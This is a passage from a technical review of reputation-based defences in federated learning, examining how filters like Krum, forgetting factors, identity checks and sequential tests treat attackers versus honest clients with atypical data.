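Honest clients have lower reputations under filters that reject more of their updates. AutoDFL misses half of the malicious updates, and its attackers keep a reputation of 0.42. DeepSight rejects nothing, yet its attackers still end up with lower reputations than honest clients, so the simulation must also have given attackers worse scores for closeness.

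Bouchiha and Blanc present this faithful copying as a strength, and it does help in judging a filter. But it also means that an honest client's record repeats the filter's mistakes, some of which come from the filter's settings and not from the client's behaviour. With no attackers present, every rejected update is honest, so Multi-Krum rejected 35% of honest updates when it kept 13 of 20 and about half when it kept 10. It rejected 7% of honest updates when the backdoor attack began in the first round and 26% when the attack began in round 60. Bouchiha and Blanc suggest that late attackers have had more time to blend in. A simpler explanation is that honest updates fill most of the quota of seven rejections until the attack begins.

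The simulation cannot show how atypical clients fare, because it gives every honest client the same rejection rate. Honest clients' reputations vary by only about 0.05, and this spread comes from random draws, not from differences in data. An average acceptance rate of 75% among 14 honest clients could mean that the filter accepts each of them 75% of the time, or that it accepts 12 of them 86% of the time and the other two 10% of the time. In the second case, those two would have reputations near the attackers'. Bouchiha and Blanc acknowledge that a defence can preserve accuracy and still treat discarded clients unfairly.

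R2CFL also feeds reputation back into the filter by using it to weight the averages that Multi-Krum compares. Suppose that a neighbourhood contains five clients with a reputation of 0.9 and one with 0.4, and that reputation determines half of each weight. The low-reputation client then gets 12.4% of the weight, compared with 16.7% under equal weighting, so the averages contain less of its data.

A separate problem is that the published formula reduces β as reputation gains influence. In the recommended setting, β falls to 0.475 by round 25, so the latest score then counts for more than all earlier scores combined. A reputation weighted so heavily toward the latest score would not average out even chance errors. The small spread in the simulated reputations suggests that the simulation gave earlier scores more weight than the formula does.

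### Counting the honest clients removed

In *MURIM*, Madabushi, Wasif and Cho (2025) counted the honest clients that their system removed because of the clients' records. The system pays clients to take part and tries to catch those that lie about their computing power or add more noise to their updates than the server allows. It infers excess noise from how much an update contributes to the overall direction of training. If one client's contribution is far outside the range of the others, the server counts this as evidence against that client, although unusual data could also cause it. The evidence accumulates into a reliability score, and the server removes clients whose scores fall below a threshold.

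The experiments had 90 honest clients and 10 Byzantine clients. When the clients' data were similar, the server removed all the Byzantine clients and no honest ones at every threshold tested. The next table shows the results when the data differed between clients. ADULT is a dataset of US income records.

| Data | Threshold | Honest clients removed (of 90) | Liars left (of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
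| MNIST | 0.07 | 0 | 1.0 |
| MNIST | 0.10 | 3.8 | 0 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.07 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.10 | 3.7 | 0 |
| ADULT | 0.10 | 0 | 1.4 |
| ADULT | 0.20 | 5.1 | 0 |
| ADULT | 0.30 | 10.0 | 0 |

To catch the last liar or so, the server also removed about four or five honest clients. On the uneven income data, the strictest threshold (0.30) removed as many honest clients as liars. It removed no honest clients when the income data were evenly mixed, so the errors come from differences between clients' data, and accumulating evidence does not eliminate them. Accuracy did not reliably reveal these errors. On the uneven income data, it was highest (63.1%) at a threshold of 0.25, where the server removed 7.6 honest clients. Madabushi and colleagues did not test a version without a record, so the experiment does not show whether accumulating evidence led to more or fewer wrongful removals.

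Shrestha and Joshi (2026), in *Peer-Relative Trust-Guided Update Screening*, varied heterogeneity directly. Their server has 1,000 trusted images and measures how much each update alone would change the model's accuracy on them. It rejects an update whose effect is far below that round's median. It also rejects an update if the following quality score is below 0.55:

D = (1 + c)/2 × e^(−max(0, r − 1.5))

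Here c is the cosine similarity to the coordinate-wise median and r is the update's length relative to the median length. An honest update of normal length at a right angle to the median scores 0.5, so the server rejects it even if it would improve the model.

Fifty clients, 10 of them training on false labels, took turns over 100 rounds.

| | Moderate skew (α = 0.5) | Severe skew (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
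| Honest updates kept | 90.3% | 76.9% |
| Malicious updates rejected | 95.8% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy with screening | 98.4% | 95.3% |
| Accuracy with trust weights only | 98.4% | 96.4% |

As the data became more uneven, the screen rejected more honest updates and accepted more malicious ones. Under severe skew, the model performed slightly better when the server accepted every update and only adjusted each one's weight.

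Shrestha and Joshi point out that the figures do not show which honest clients had their updates rejected. Each client took part in about 20 rounds, and the server rejected 23.1% of honest updates under severe skew. If the rejections fell at random, probably none of the 40 honest clients would have more than half of its updates rejected. But if the server rejected every update from nine of them and none from the other 31, the overall rate would be almost the same, at 22.5%. Counting rejections per client would distinguish these cases.

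The screen uses only the current round, so a poor record cannot cause a rejection. The server also keeps a trust score that combines current and past behaviour, and this score sets the weights. At the end of training under severe skew, it separated honest clients from attackers almost perfectly. A simpler score, based only on the latest effect on the trusted images, separated them completely and gave about the same accuracy (96.5%). The trusted images seem to account for most of the separation, with the record adding little.

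Tusar and Sazid (2026), in *When Does Trust Help?*, tested memory more directly, in systems that detect network intrusions. Their defence also uses trusted data to score clients. Adding a memory of past scores lowered a backdoor's success rate from 49% to 39%, but results varied by 25 percentage points or more between runs, so the difference could easily be chance. They also rebuilt another team's defence that scores suspicion over time. Their version did no better than plain averaging. They suspect it excluded honest clients with skewed data, but they did not measure this and do not blame the original design.

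### Blame for a shared round

Some honest clients lose reputation because they take part in the same rounds as malicious ones. *Fast, Private, and Protected* (Assumpcao and Villas, 2025) proposes a scheme, FPP, for servers that use secure aggregation and therefore have no access to individual updates. Such a server can detect that a round went badly but cannot identify who was responsible, so it penalises every client that took part.

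After each round, a group of clients measures the new model's error on their own data. If the average error is more than 1.25 times that of the last approved model, the server restores the approved model and multiplies each participant's reputation by 0.85. Otherwise, it multiplies each participant's reputation by 1.2, up to a maximum of 1. Clients with higher reputations are more likely to get into later rounds.

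If an honest client shares one bad round with an attacker, its reputation falls from 1 to 0.85, and a single good round restores it to 1. A client loses reputation over time only if more than about 53% of its rounds are bad. Assumpcao and Villas tested the scheme with 11 honest clients and one attacker, and six of the 12 clients trained in each round. The attacker ended with a reputation of about 0.05, which takes about 18 penalties without a recovery. Every honest client had at least 0.85.

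If the server mixes the groups at random, shared blame falls on honest clients at random too. When the server chooses six of the 12 clients this way, an honest participant shares its round with the attacker 45% of the time, just below the break-even point. With two attackers, the figure would be 73%, and honest clients would also lose reputation, but more slowly than the attackers. The server would then gradually choose the attackers less often, and the honest clients could recover.

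The blame would persist if the same clients kept training alongside the attacker. This could happen among phones that are free only at the same hour of the night. FPP also favours clients whose data gives the model the highest error, so an atypical client may train more often while attackers are still active and receive more of the blame.

### How exclusion can make a client look stranger

So far, an atypical client's flag rate has been treated as constant. It could rise after exclusion, because the client's data no longer shape the model. As the model improves for the remaining clients, their updates shrink, while the excluded client's updates stay large. If the server reconsiders the client later, it may look more suspicious than it did when it was first removed.

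Suppose, for instance, that each of the five honest clients from the Krum example has its own best value for the parameter and sends the difference between that value and the current one. If the parameter starts at 0, the first updates are 0.8, 0.9, 1.2 and 1.4 from clients A to D and 2.2 from E. With plain averaging, the parameter settles at 1.3 if the server includes E and at 1.075 if it excludes E.

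| | First round | Later, E included | Later, E excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| E's update | 2.2 | 0.9 | 1.125 |
| Median length of the others' updates | 1.05 | 0.25 | 0.225 |
| E's length relative to that median | 2.1 | 3.6 | 5.0 |
| E's distance from the others' average | 1.125 | 1.125 | 1.125 |

Under a limit of 2.5 times the median update length, like PoCQ's, E passes at first and fails later. Much of this change happens even if the server includes E, because the others' updates shrink as training settles. Excluding E then adds to the change. The result of a test based on distance between updates would not change, because here every client's update changes by the same amount when the parameter moves, so whether the loop exists depends partly on the test.

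The answer also depends on whether one model could suit every client. *Clustered Federated Learning* (2019) reports an experiment in which two clients trained on handwritten digits for 1,000 rounds. When their data were compatible, the average update and the largest client update both shrank. When their data conflicted, the average update went to zero, but the largest client update stopped shrinking and even grew. The server included both clients throughout, so conflicting data can make a client look strange even if it is never excluded. If a hospital's cases are rare but compatible with everyone else's, including the hospital would make its updates shrink like the others'. Excluding it prevents this, so the loop may do most harm to the clients that the model could have learned to serve.

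An attack can also make honest clients look suspicious. According to *FedGuard* (2025), honest clients that receive a poisoned model send back abnormally distant gradients, which makes it easier for further attacks to defeat Krum. The poisoned model has moved away from all the honest clients at once, and a server that keeps a record would count the resulting flags against them.

No experiment appears to have measured whether excluding a client makes its later updates more unusual and so leads to further exclusion. Abed and colleagues argue that when an honest client is removed by mistake, the model permanently loses the contribution of its data, but their simulations do not track how that client's updates would have changed. Malkani found that some hospitals had no influence throughout entire training runs and that hospitals left out had large losses, but did not report how far their updates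 drifted from round to round. Researchers could measure this effect by having an excluded client keep calculating updates that the server tests but never applies, then comparing how often it is flagged with how often the same client is flagged in an otherwise identical run that includes it.

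## Can attackers exploit the record?

The flag rates used so far assume that an attacker behaves the same way throughout training. An attacker that knows about the record can instead behave well until the server trusts it and then attack, alternate between honest and harmful updates, or return under a new identity after exclusion. It can also try to damage the records of honest clients. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* (2025) warns that reputation systems need careful design because attackers may earn trust before attacking or collude to raise one another's ratings. Dropping the record would not fully solve the problem, because small, consistent biases defeat rules without one. Each of these tactics has a partial defence, but the defences also disadvantage some honest clients.

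### Building up trust before an attack

Many reputation systems, including AFA, estimate a client's reliability by counting its good and bad outcomes. *The Beta Reputation System* (Jøsang and Ismail, 2002) described such a method for online commerce. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the underlying model assumes each participant has a fixed probability of behaving well. An attacker can exploit this assumption by changing its behaviour. AFA blocks a new client after six bad rounds in a row, but under the same rule, a client that first sends 100 good updates can send about 125 bad ones before the server blocks it.

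The usual remedy is a forgetting factor λ below one. Each round, the server multiplies the old counts by λ before adding the latest outcome. With λ = 0.95, an outcome counts for 0.95 after one round and 0.60 after ten, and its weight halves about every 13.5 rounds. The weights 1 + 0.95 + 0.95² + … add up to 1/(1 − 0.95) = 20, so the record never holds more than about 20 rounds' worth of evidence.

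The table shows the effect of different values. Reputation here is the good count divided by the total, and both counts start at 1. The last column gives the number of bad rounds needed, after 100 good rounds, to bring a client's reputation below one half.

| Forgetting factor | Evidence halves in | Effective memory | Bad rounds needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 3.1 rounds | 5 rounds | 4 |
| 0.90 | 6.6 rounds | 10 rounds | 7 |
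| 0.95 | 13.5 rounds | 20 rounds | 14 |
| 0.99 | 69 rounds | 100 rounds | 49 |
| 1 (no forgetting) | never | unlimited | 101 |

The last column also gives the number of good rounds that a wrongly flagged client needs to recover. If a badly set test flagged an honest hospital for 100 rounds and the server then corrected the test, the hospital would need that many good rounds to bring its reputation back above one half. A long memory therefore protects a client that used to behave well, but it also keeps a wrongly flagged client's reputation low for longer. A short memory lets both the hospital and an attacker that pauses its attack recover quickly.

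A short memory also makes reputations noisier, although they still average 0.4 for an atypical honest client and 0.2 for a constant attacker. Their standard deviation is about 0.03 with λ = 0.99, which makes the two clients easy to tell apart, but about 0.15 with λ = 0.80, so their reputations often overlap.

### Alternating attacks and asymmetric penalties

An attacker can also mix good and bad rounds so that its reputation never falls far. Many systems therefore update reputation asymmetrically, so that a client loses more trust in a bad round than it gains in a good one. Younesi and colleagues set FLARE's loss (0.15) above its gain (0.05) to stop attackers from profiting by alternating, and Bouchiha and Blanc use an asymmetric average for their longer-term reputations. A client's reputation holds steady when the fraction of rounds in which it is flagged equals the gain divided by the sum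 of the gain and the loss. This fraction is 25% in FLARE and would be 50% if the gain and loss were equal.

The alternating attackers in FLARE's experiments poisoned 30% of their updates. If a test flags 80% of their harmful updates and 10% of their honest ones, it flags these attackers in 31% of rounds. The next table compares the average change in reputation per round, ignoring the upper and lower limits.

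| Client | Flag rate | Gain 0.10, loss 0.10 | Gain 0.05, loss 0.15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest | 10% | +0.080 | +0.030 |
| Alternating attacker | 31% | +0.038 | −0.012 |
| Mildly atypical honest | 40% | +0.020 | −0.030 |
| Atypical honest | 60% | −0.020 | −0.070 |
| Constant attacker | 80% | −0.060 | −0.110 |

Under asymmetric updating, the alternating attacker loses trust instead of gaining it, but so does the mildly atypical client, and more than twice as fast. The attacker can recover by poisoning only one update in five, which lowers its flag rate to 24%. A clinic cannot lower its flag rate this way because it cannot choose different patients.

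The penalty also takes time to work. At an average loss of 0.012 per report, the alternating attacker needs about 20 reports to fall from 0.5 to 0.25, about as many as a FLARE client would send in the whole run. With 20% of clients attacking, FLARE reached 87.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under alternating attacks and 88.6% under constant random noise. The small difference is encouraging, although alternating attackers send fewer harmful updates.

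Another response is to shorten the memory and stop judging clients. *Dynamic Byzantine-Robust Learning* studies clients that switch between honest and Byzantine behaviour, either to evade detection or because a software update opens or closes a security hole. After a client turns honest, its earlier misbehaviour affects training until those rounds leave the server's or the client's memory. In a run of 10,000 rounds, ignoring constants, the memory covers the whole run for Alistarh and colleagues' filter, about 316 rounds for SafeguardSGD and 100 for worker momentum. The paper's method, DynaBRO, needs memory that grows only logarithmically with the number of rounds.

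In each round, DynaBRO's server draws a random number J, which is 1 with probability one half, 2 with probability one quarter, and so on. The clients calculate gradients from batches of 1, 2^(J−1) and 2^J examples. The server applies a robust rule to each set of gradients and combines the results as

g = g_0 + 2^J × (g_J − g_(J−1))

The factor 2^J compensates for the rarity of large batches. On average, successive differences cancel and leave the estimate from the largest permitted batch, even though most rounds need only a few examples. That estimate has little noise that could conceal an attack. But if a client turns Byzantine partway through a large batch, the same factor magnifies the damage, so DynaBRO adds a filter.

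If clients switch in no more than about √T of T rounds, the method converges almost as fast as if they never switched. Beyond that, performance worsens in proportion to the number of switching rounds. The proof assumes that every honest client draws from the same data, so it doesn't cover clients with atypical data.

### Reputation that fades and penalties that expire

Two designs from 2026 let clients regain trust in different ways. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (Jia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system without a central server in which reputation fades gradually. It uses the counts described above, with λ = 0.95 and both counts starting at 1. After each round, at least three clients test an update on separate parts of a public set of labelled images, and the outcome counts as good if a majority finds that the update improves the model. Each update's weight is proportional to the client's reputation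 and number of training examples.

The tests used CIFAR-10 with moderately uneven data. The system chose 100 of 200 training machines in each round. When 20% of them reversed their updates, the system reached 72.6% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for the best other serverless defence. Jia and colleagues call this lead modest. Under the ALIE attack, the system reached 67.3%, compared with 58.4% for Krum.

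The record took a long time to become useful. In a test where 20% of the machines were unreliable and failed 40% of the time, the reputations of honest and unreliable machines separated after about 50 rounds, half the length of the main training run. Until then, the system performed about as well as plain averaging. Honest machines ended with reputations above 0.85 and unreliable ones below 0.40. It is unclear why the unreliable machines scored so low, since the formula should give a machine that fails 40% of the time a reputation of about 0.6.

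Jia and colleagues acknowledge that they have not analysed what they call reputation farming, in which attackers build up a reputation before attacking. They regard the forgetting factor as a partial defence. According to the earlier table, such an attacker could send 14 bad updates before its reputation fell below one half.

The other design uses a penalty that expires instead of a fading reputation. *Robust Federated Learning for Malicious Clients using Loss Trend Deviation Detection* (Bhaskar, Minimol and Binu, 2026) proposes a server that monitors the training loss (error) each client reports. The server flags a client if its loss jumps, which may indicate poisoning, or if its loss barely changes while still high, which may indicate that the client is not really training.

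Each flag sets the client's penalty counter to a fixed number M, and each clean round lowers it by one. The client has a reduced weight until the counter reaches zero. It then regains its full weight, however many times the server has flagged it.

To compare the designs, suppose M is 5 and the reduced weight is 0.2. These values are illustrative, because the paper does not give the ones it used. If a client is flagged independently in each round with probability q, it is under penalty in a fraction 1 − (1 − q)^5 of rounds. The average weights, before adjusting for the amount of data, are as follows.

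| Client | Flag rate | Fading reputation | Expiring penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical honest | 10% | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Mildly atypical honest | 40% | 0.60 | 0.26 |
| Atypical honest | 60% | 0.40 | 0.21 |
| Constant attacker | 80% | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The expiring penalty treats atypical clients almost exactly like attackers, because atypical clients rarely go five rounds without a flag. But if a client's problem ends after a long run of flags, five clean rounds restore its full weight, whereas a fading reputation takes 14 clean rounds to reach 0.5 and 45 to reach 0.9. However, an attacker can also regain full weight by avoiding flags for five rounds.

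In the only experiment, five clients trained on unevenly divided MNIST digits for 20 rounds, and one falsified its reported loss. The defence reached 84% accuracy, compared with 41% for plain averaging. This result is hard to interpret because plain averaging does not use reported losses, so a false report alone should not harm it. Bhaskar and colleagues did not compare the defence with other defences or with a version without the counter.

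The server also has to trust the numbers it receives, so an attacker can escape detection by reporting a plausible loss. An honest client with rare data might also fail the test. If the shared model has stopped improving on that client's data, the client's loss stays high and barely changes, which the server treats as a sign that the client isn't training.

### Returning under a new identity

A client whose reputation is below the starting value has a reason to leave and rejoin under a new identity. Szeląg, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Identity-Based Identification against Adaptive Adversaries in Federated Learning*, simulated this with 20 clients and a model that predicts diabetes from survey answers. Attackers first sent random noise. When the server disconnected them, they immediately returned and switched to the ALIE attack.

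Without identity checks, final accuracy was 50.5% under Krum, about the same as guessing on a yes-or-no question, and 58.1% under the trimmed mean. Szeląg and colleagues then gave each client a secret key tied to its identity and required it to prove it held the key before joining. This let the server refuse clients it had already removed, and accuracy rose to 74.0% and 74.6%, respectively.

Szeląg and colleagues acknowledge that a ban of this kind depends on detecting the right clients. They divided the data equally, so the experiment shows little about atypical clients. Krum and the trimmed mean routinely discard honest data, so neither is a sound basis for a ban on its own. If the server bans an honest hospital, the identity check also prevents the hospital from returning.

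When the server cannot verify identities, it can make newcomers earn their influence. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) found that cooperation can survive in online communities where people can easily obtain new names if newcomers, including honest ones, accept poor treatment from members with established reputations.

In OpenCLAW-Nexus, new identities start with a reputation of 0.5 and must wait 100 cycles before they can coordinate aggregation or take part in the most important votes. The waiting period does not cover ordinary training, so an attacker that returns under a new identity can send updates immediately. For the same amount of data, the attacker and a clinic that has just joined each get about 59% of the weight of an established client with a reputation of 0.85.

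Jia and colleagues also tested a Sybil attack, in which one attacker creates many identities. With 1,000 honest participants and 300 fake ones, the system correctly accepted or rejected new models 84.2% of the time, compared with 62.8% when each newcomer had to solve a computational puzzle and 47.6% when votes depended on a fixed initial stake. Reputation helps because 300 newcomers with a reputation of 0.5 make up 23% of the participants but hold only 15% of the total reputation if the others are at 0.85.

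The same system keeps a client's score if the client returns within 100 cycles. After a longer absence, the score apparently resets to 0.5. An attacker could then erase a bad reputation by waiting, and the reset could also hurt a reputable hospital that goes offline for maintenance.

Another defence against fake identities is to distrust clients whose updates are too similar to each other. *Hybrid Reputation Aggregation* describes FoolsGold, an earlier method that gives more trust over time to clients whose contributions are unique. Unlike most of the methods discussed here, FoolsGold favours atypical honest clients, but it might treat two honest hospitals with very similar patients as one attacker using two identities.

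### Making honest clients look bad

If reputation depends on comparisons with other clients, an attacker can lower an honest client's reputation without changing its update. Suppose the five honest clients from the Krum example send 0.8, 0.9, 1.2, 1.4 and 2.2, and PoCQ's limit of 2.5 times the median of the others applies to this one parameter. With no attackers, client E's update of 2.2 is about 2.1 times the median and passes. If two attackers join and both send 0.8, the median of the others falls from 1.05 to 0.85. E's update is then about 2.6 times the median and fails.

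The attackers look harmless because they send the same value as honest client A. The other honest clients also pass, so the attack harms only the atypical honest client. PoCQ can defend against what Abed and colleagues call bad-mouthing by exposing validators whose votes contradict their published numbers, but that doesn't help here because every number is correct.

Azz (2024), in *Fair and Robust Federated Learning Under Byzantines*, demonstrated a related weakness in RFFL, a system that uses reputation to reward useful contributions. Simple attacks could take reputation from honest participants until the system removed them. Azz also designed an attack that slowly shifts parts of the aggregate while keeping every participant in the system. Attacks were easier with few participants. Adding a robust aggregation rule protected against the slow attack, although such rules have their own drawbacks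 for atypical clients.

Assumpcao and Villas use shared penalties, so an attacker that harms honest clients' reputations also harms its own. In other systems, an attacker can shift all the blame to other clients. *Enhanced Security and Privacy via Fragmented Federated Learning* (2022) describes a system in which clients exchange pieces of their updates for privacy before sending them to the server. An attacker can pass its poisoned pieces to others and submit a clean update itself, which raises its own reputation and lowers that of its partners.

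To counter this, that system adds a second, local reputation. Each client scores the partners it has exchanged pieces with and refuses further exchanges with those that score badly. Attackers then have to keep their poisoned pieces or send them to the server themselves. But if the scores depend on similarity to other updates, a clinic with unusual data might also lose its partners and the privacy that the exchange provides.

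False votes are another risk. If 20% of evaluators in a system like OpenCLAW-Nexus always voted against honest updates, a randomly chosen panel of three would have a dishonest majority about 10% of the time. Larger panels reduce this risk, to about 6% with five evaluators.

Jia and colleagues also test whether pairs of clients vote suspiciously alike and penalise those that do. They use a 1% significance level, so if the system tested all 499,500 pairs among 1,000 clients, about 5,000 would be flagged by chance. Honest evaluators also tend to agree because they usually judge the same updates correctly.

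### When clients rarely take part

All these problems are worse when only a few clients report in each round. Suppose that 10 of 100 clients are Byzantine and the server draws five at random. The chance that at least three of the five are Byzantine is

[C(10,3) × C(90,2) + C(10,4) × C(90,1) + C(10,5)] / C(100,5) ≈ 0.66%

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k clients from n. Maric and Abbas give the general formula and show how the risk accumulates. If P is the risk in one round, the chance of at least one such round in W independent rounds is 1 − (1 − P)^W. Over 200 rounds, this comes to about 74%. Drawing ten clients instead of five reduces the chance of a Byzantine majority to about 0.003% per round and 0.6% over the whole run.

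These figures assume that attackers take part as often as honest clients. Maric and Abbas point out that attackers may instead skip rounds with many honest clients and join small rounds together. If each of the 90 honest clients has a 5% chance of joining a round and each of the 10 attackers has a 45% chance, the two groups send the same number of updates on average.

Their main remedy is to require a minimum number of participants in each round. In one simulation, 15% of 200 clients were Byzantine and each client had a 3% chance of joining a round, so about six took part each time. Requiring eight participants removed the sudden errors that attackers caused in small rounds, but the server skipped roughly three quarters of rounds, which slowed training. Saving updates until eight had arrived avoided most of this delay.

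Maric and Abbas also suggest limiting the weight of clients that participate unusually often or rarely. This could stop attackers from flooding a round, but it would penalise a phone with poor reception, or a hospital that is always online in a federation of mostly phones.

Low participation also leaves the server with little evidence about each client. When it draws five of 100 clients per round for 200 rounds, each client reports only ten times on average. If the server applies a forgetting factor of 0.95 in every round, the record holds the equivalent of 20 rounds. Each client reports once on average in that time, which leaves almost no evidence. If the server applies the factor only when a client reports, the record holds the equivalent of 20 reports per client. These would take about 400 rounds to collect, so the server forgets very little during training.

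With so few reports, an attacker can greatly reduce its chance of exclusion by timing its attacks well. Suppose the server excludes any client flagged in more than half of ten reports. An attacker whose attacks are flagged 80% of the time has a 97% chance of exclusion if it attacks in every report. If it behaves honestly in the first five and attacks in the last five, the chance falls to 17%. An atypical honest client with a 60% flag rate has a 63% chance of exclusion, almost four times that of the attacker that waits.

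## How should past evidence, current evidence and the cost of error be combined?

The rule in the last example, which excludes any client flagged in more than half of its reports, is simple, but its cut-off isn't based on the harm of excluding an honest client or keeping a Byzantine one. A better rule would weigh those harms against how likely the client is to be Byzantine, given all the evidence so far.

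### A threshold based on costs

Let p be the probability that a client is an attacker, C_false the cost of excluding an honest client and C_miss the cost of keeping an attacker. Excluding the client is a mistake only if it is honest, so the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_false. Keeping it is a mistake only if it is an attacker, so the expected cost is p × C_miss. Exclusion is the cheaper choice when

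p > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

If excluding an honest client is as bad as keeping an attacker, the server should exclude a client when the probability that it is an attacker exceeds 50%. If excluding an honest client is nine times as bad, the threshold rises to 90%.

The server can calculate p using odds, which are p/(1 − p). By Bayes' rule, each round's result changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the result from an attacker) / (probability of the result from an honest client)

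The fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio. Past evidence determines the old odds, current evidence determines the likelihood ratio, and the costs of error determine how high the odds must rise before the server acts.

With the invented rates from earlier, the test flags an attacker in 80% of rounds and a typical honest client in 10%, so each flag multiplies the odds that a client is an attacker by 8. If 10% of clients are attackers, those odds start at 1 to 9. One flag raises them to 8 to 9, a probability of 47%. A second flag raises the probability to 88% and a third to 98%, so with a 90% threshold the server excludes a client after three consecutive flags. A clean round multiplies the odds by 0.2/0.9, or about 0.22, which cancels most of the effect of one flag.

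Now suppose the server knows that this client, if honest, is atypical and would get flagged 60% of the time. Each flag then multiplies the odds by only 0.8/0.6, or 4/3. To pass the threshold, the odds must grow 81-fold, from 1:9 to 9:1, which takes 16 consecutive flags. A single clean round halves the odds, which undoes more than two flags.

If the test flagged attackers and atypical clients equally often, the likelihood ratio would be 1, and no number of flags would justify excluding a client. The ratio can even be below 1, as with FUSE under the ALIE attack on news articles, where a rejection was evidence that the client was honest.

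### Why an average error rate convicts atypical clients

A server rarely knows which honest clients are atypical, so it might use the average false identification rate for every client. In the earlier federation of 10 attackers, 80 typical honest clients and 10 atypical ones, that rate was about 16%. Using this average gives the correct probability that a client flagged once is an attacker. The test flags an average of 8 attackers and 14 honest clients per round, so that probability is 36%.

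The server overestimates the probability of an attack if it applies the same average rate again in the next round, because many of the honest clients flagged once are atypical and likely to be flagged again. After three consecutive flags, the average rate implies a 94% probability of an attack. But on average 5.12 attackers, 2.16 atypical honest clients and 0.08 typical ones would be flagged three times in a row, so the true probability is 70%.

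The error grows as the record gets longer. The next table shows the probability that the server would assign to a client flagged in exactly 60% of rounds, which is the average rate for an atypical honest client.

| What the server assumes about the client if it is honest | 6 flags in 10 rounds | 12 flags in 20 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Flag rate of 10% | 98.6% | over 99.9% |
| Average flag rate of 16% | 87% | 99.7% |
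| Either 10% or 60%, in the proportions above | 26% | 11% |
| Flag rate of 60% | 4% | 1% |

Under the first two assumptions, more evidence increases the server's confidence in a false conclusion. The third assumption requires a rough estimate of how many clients are atypical, but not their identities. Under this assumption, the server excludes a client only after eight consecutive flags.

All these calculations multiply likelihood ratios, which is valid only if a client's rounds are independent once we know what kind of client it is. They may not be. A hospital trains on much the same patients each round, and if it sends a running average of its gradients, as with worker momentum, consecutive updates share most of their content. In the extreme case, 60% of atypical clients might be flagged in every round and the other 40% never. The first flag would still multiply the odds that the client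 is an attacker by 4/3, but later flags would not change them, so a client with a thousand flags would have a 13% probability of being an attacker.

Milder correlation also weakens the evidence. If every pair of rounds has correlation ρ, then n rounds contain roughly as much information as n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. With ρ = 0.2, sixteen flags count as about four, and no record, however long, counts as more than five. Five flags with a likelihood ratio of 4/3 each raise a 10% probability to only 32%, so the server would never have grounds to exclude the client.

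### Waiting for more evidence

The cost threshold assumes that the server must decide now, but the server can often wait another round. For the client with two flags and an 88% probability of being an attacker, with C_false at 9 and C_miss at 1, the expected cost is 0.88 if the server keeps it for the rest of training and 1.11 if the server excludes it. If the server waits one round and excludes the client only if it is flagged a third time, the expected cost of mistakes falls to 0.29. Waiting is therefore worthwhile unless the attacker can do about two thirds of its total damage in that one round.

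The standard method for such decisions is the sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed for industrial quality control in the 1940s. The server multiplies the likelihood ratios as before, excludes the client if the product reaches an upper limit, clears it if the product falls to a lower limit, and otherwise waits. If the server wants to exclude at most about 1% of honest clients and clear at most about 5% of attackers, the upper limit is 0.95/0.01 = 95 and the lower limit is 0.05/0.99 = 0.051.

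| Flag rate if honest | Consecutive flags to exclude | Consecutive clean rounds to clear | Average rounds to a decision: attacker | Average rounds to a decision: honest client |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3 | 2 | about 4 | about 3 |
| 60% | 16 | 5 | nearly 50 | about 30 |

Wald and Jacob Wolfowitz later proved that no test with the same error rates needs fewer rounds on average, if rounds are independent and the flag rates are known and constant. The 50 rounds in the second row are therefore close to the minimum average needed to distinguish an attacker from an atypical client with this test.

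Many federations cannot collect enough reports from a client to detect a small, constant bias in its updates. *Model Multiplicity for Adversarial Detection in Small Language Model Training* (2026) calculates how many reports a server needs. For a conventional test with a 5% false alarm rate and an 80% chance of detection, it needs about 7.8 × (σ/μ)², where μ is the bias and σ is the standard deviation of the noise. Detecting a bias of half a standard deviation takes 32 reports. If each client has a 2% chance of joining a round, collecting that many from one client takes 1,600 rounds on average.

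Detection also takes time when every client reports. *Sharp Gaussian approximations for Decentralized Federated Learning* (2025) simulated ten clients, five of which began attacking halfway through 500 steps. The monitor raised a false alarm in 4.6% of runs without an attack. It detected the weakest attack in only 17% of runs and one twice as strong in 97%, but on average it stopped about 160 steps after the stronger attack began.

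### TrustFed's two audits

*TrustFed* (Su, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) was an early system that used sequential testing in federated learning. In each round, the server runs a lightweight audit, which has error probability q, on some of the clients' models. It keeps a probability for every possible combination of honest and malicious clients (32 combinations for five clients) and updates all of them by Bayes' rule. When one combination becomes probable enough, the server pauses training and runs an intensive audit on the suspected clients, which must hand over the details of their training so that the server can repeat it. The server can remove a client only as a result of this second audit.

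In simulations with one to four malicious clients out of five, the lighter audit alone reached a wrong result in 35% to 40% of tests. Adding the second audit reduced this to between 5% and 9%. Using both audits also took fewer resources than giving every client the heavier audit, by 53% with one malicious client and 12% with three, but slightly more with four.

The design by Su, Zhou and colleagues is right to wait when the evidence is weak and to verify before removing anyone. But it uses one error rate q for all clients. If q is 20%, each accusation multiplies the odds that a client is malicious by 4 and each clean result divides them by 4, so an atypical client accused 60% of the time looks increasingly likely to be malicious. The second audit could still clear it, with some loss of privacy. The design also starts with all 32 combinations equally likely, which gives each client a 50% probability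 of being malicious. The objective it minimises includes audits, rewards paid to attackers and the leak of the finished model, but not the exclusion of an honest client.

### What each mistake costs

Malkani's audit showed that excluding an honest client can reduce accuracy for both that client and the others. Taik and colleagues write that the client can also suffer damage to its reputation, exclusion from future tasks, lost payments and fewer chances to collaborate. They add that such treatment can erode trust and discourage participation, and they urge developers to ask whether excluding a legitimate client would do more harm than missing an adversary. When the client is a hospital or a bank, a worse model may harm patients or customers rather than the people who chose the threshold.

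The cost of keeping an attacker is roughly the damage it does per round, which depends on the aggregation rule, times the number of rounds left. If clipping reduces that damage to a third, the cost ratio rises from 9:1 to 27:1, and the threshold for exclusion rises from 90% to 96%. Three consecutive flags are still enough to exclude a client that would be typical if honest, but an atypical one now needs 20 instead of 16. Limiting influence therefore gives the server more time to collect evidence and reduces the harm if it mistakenly keeps an attacker.

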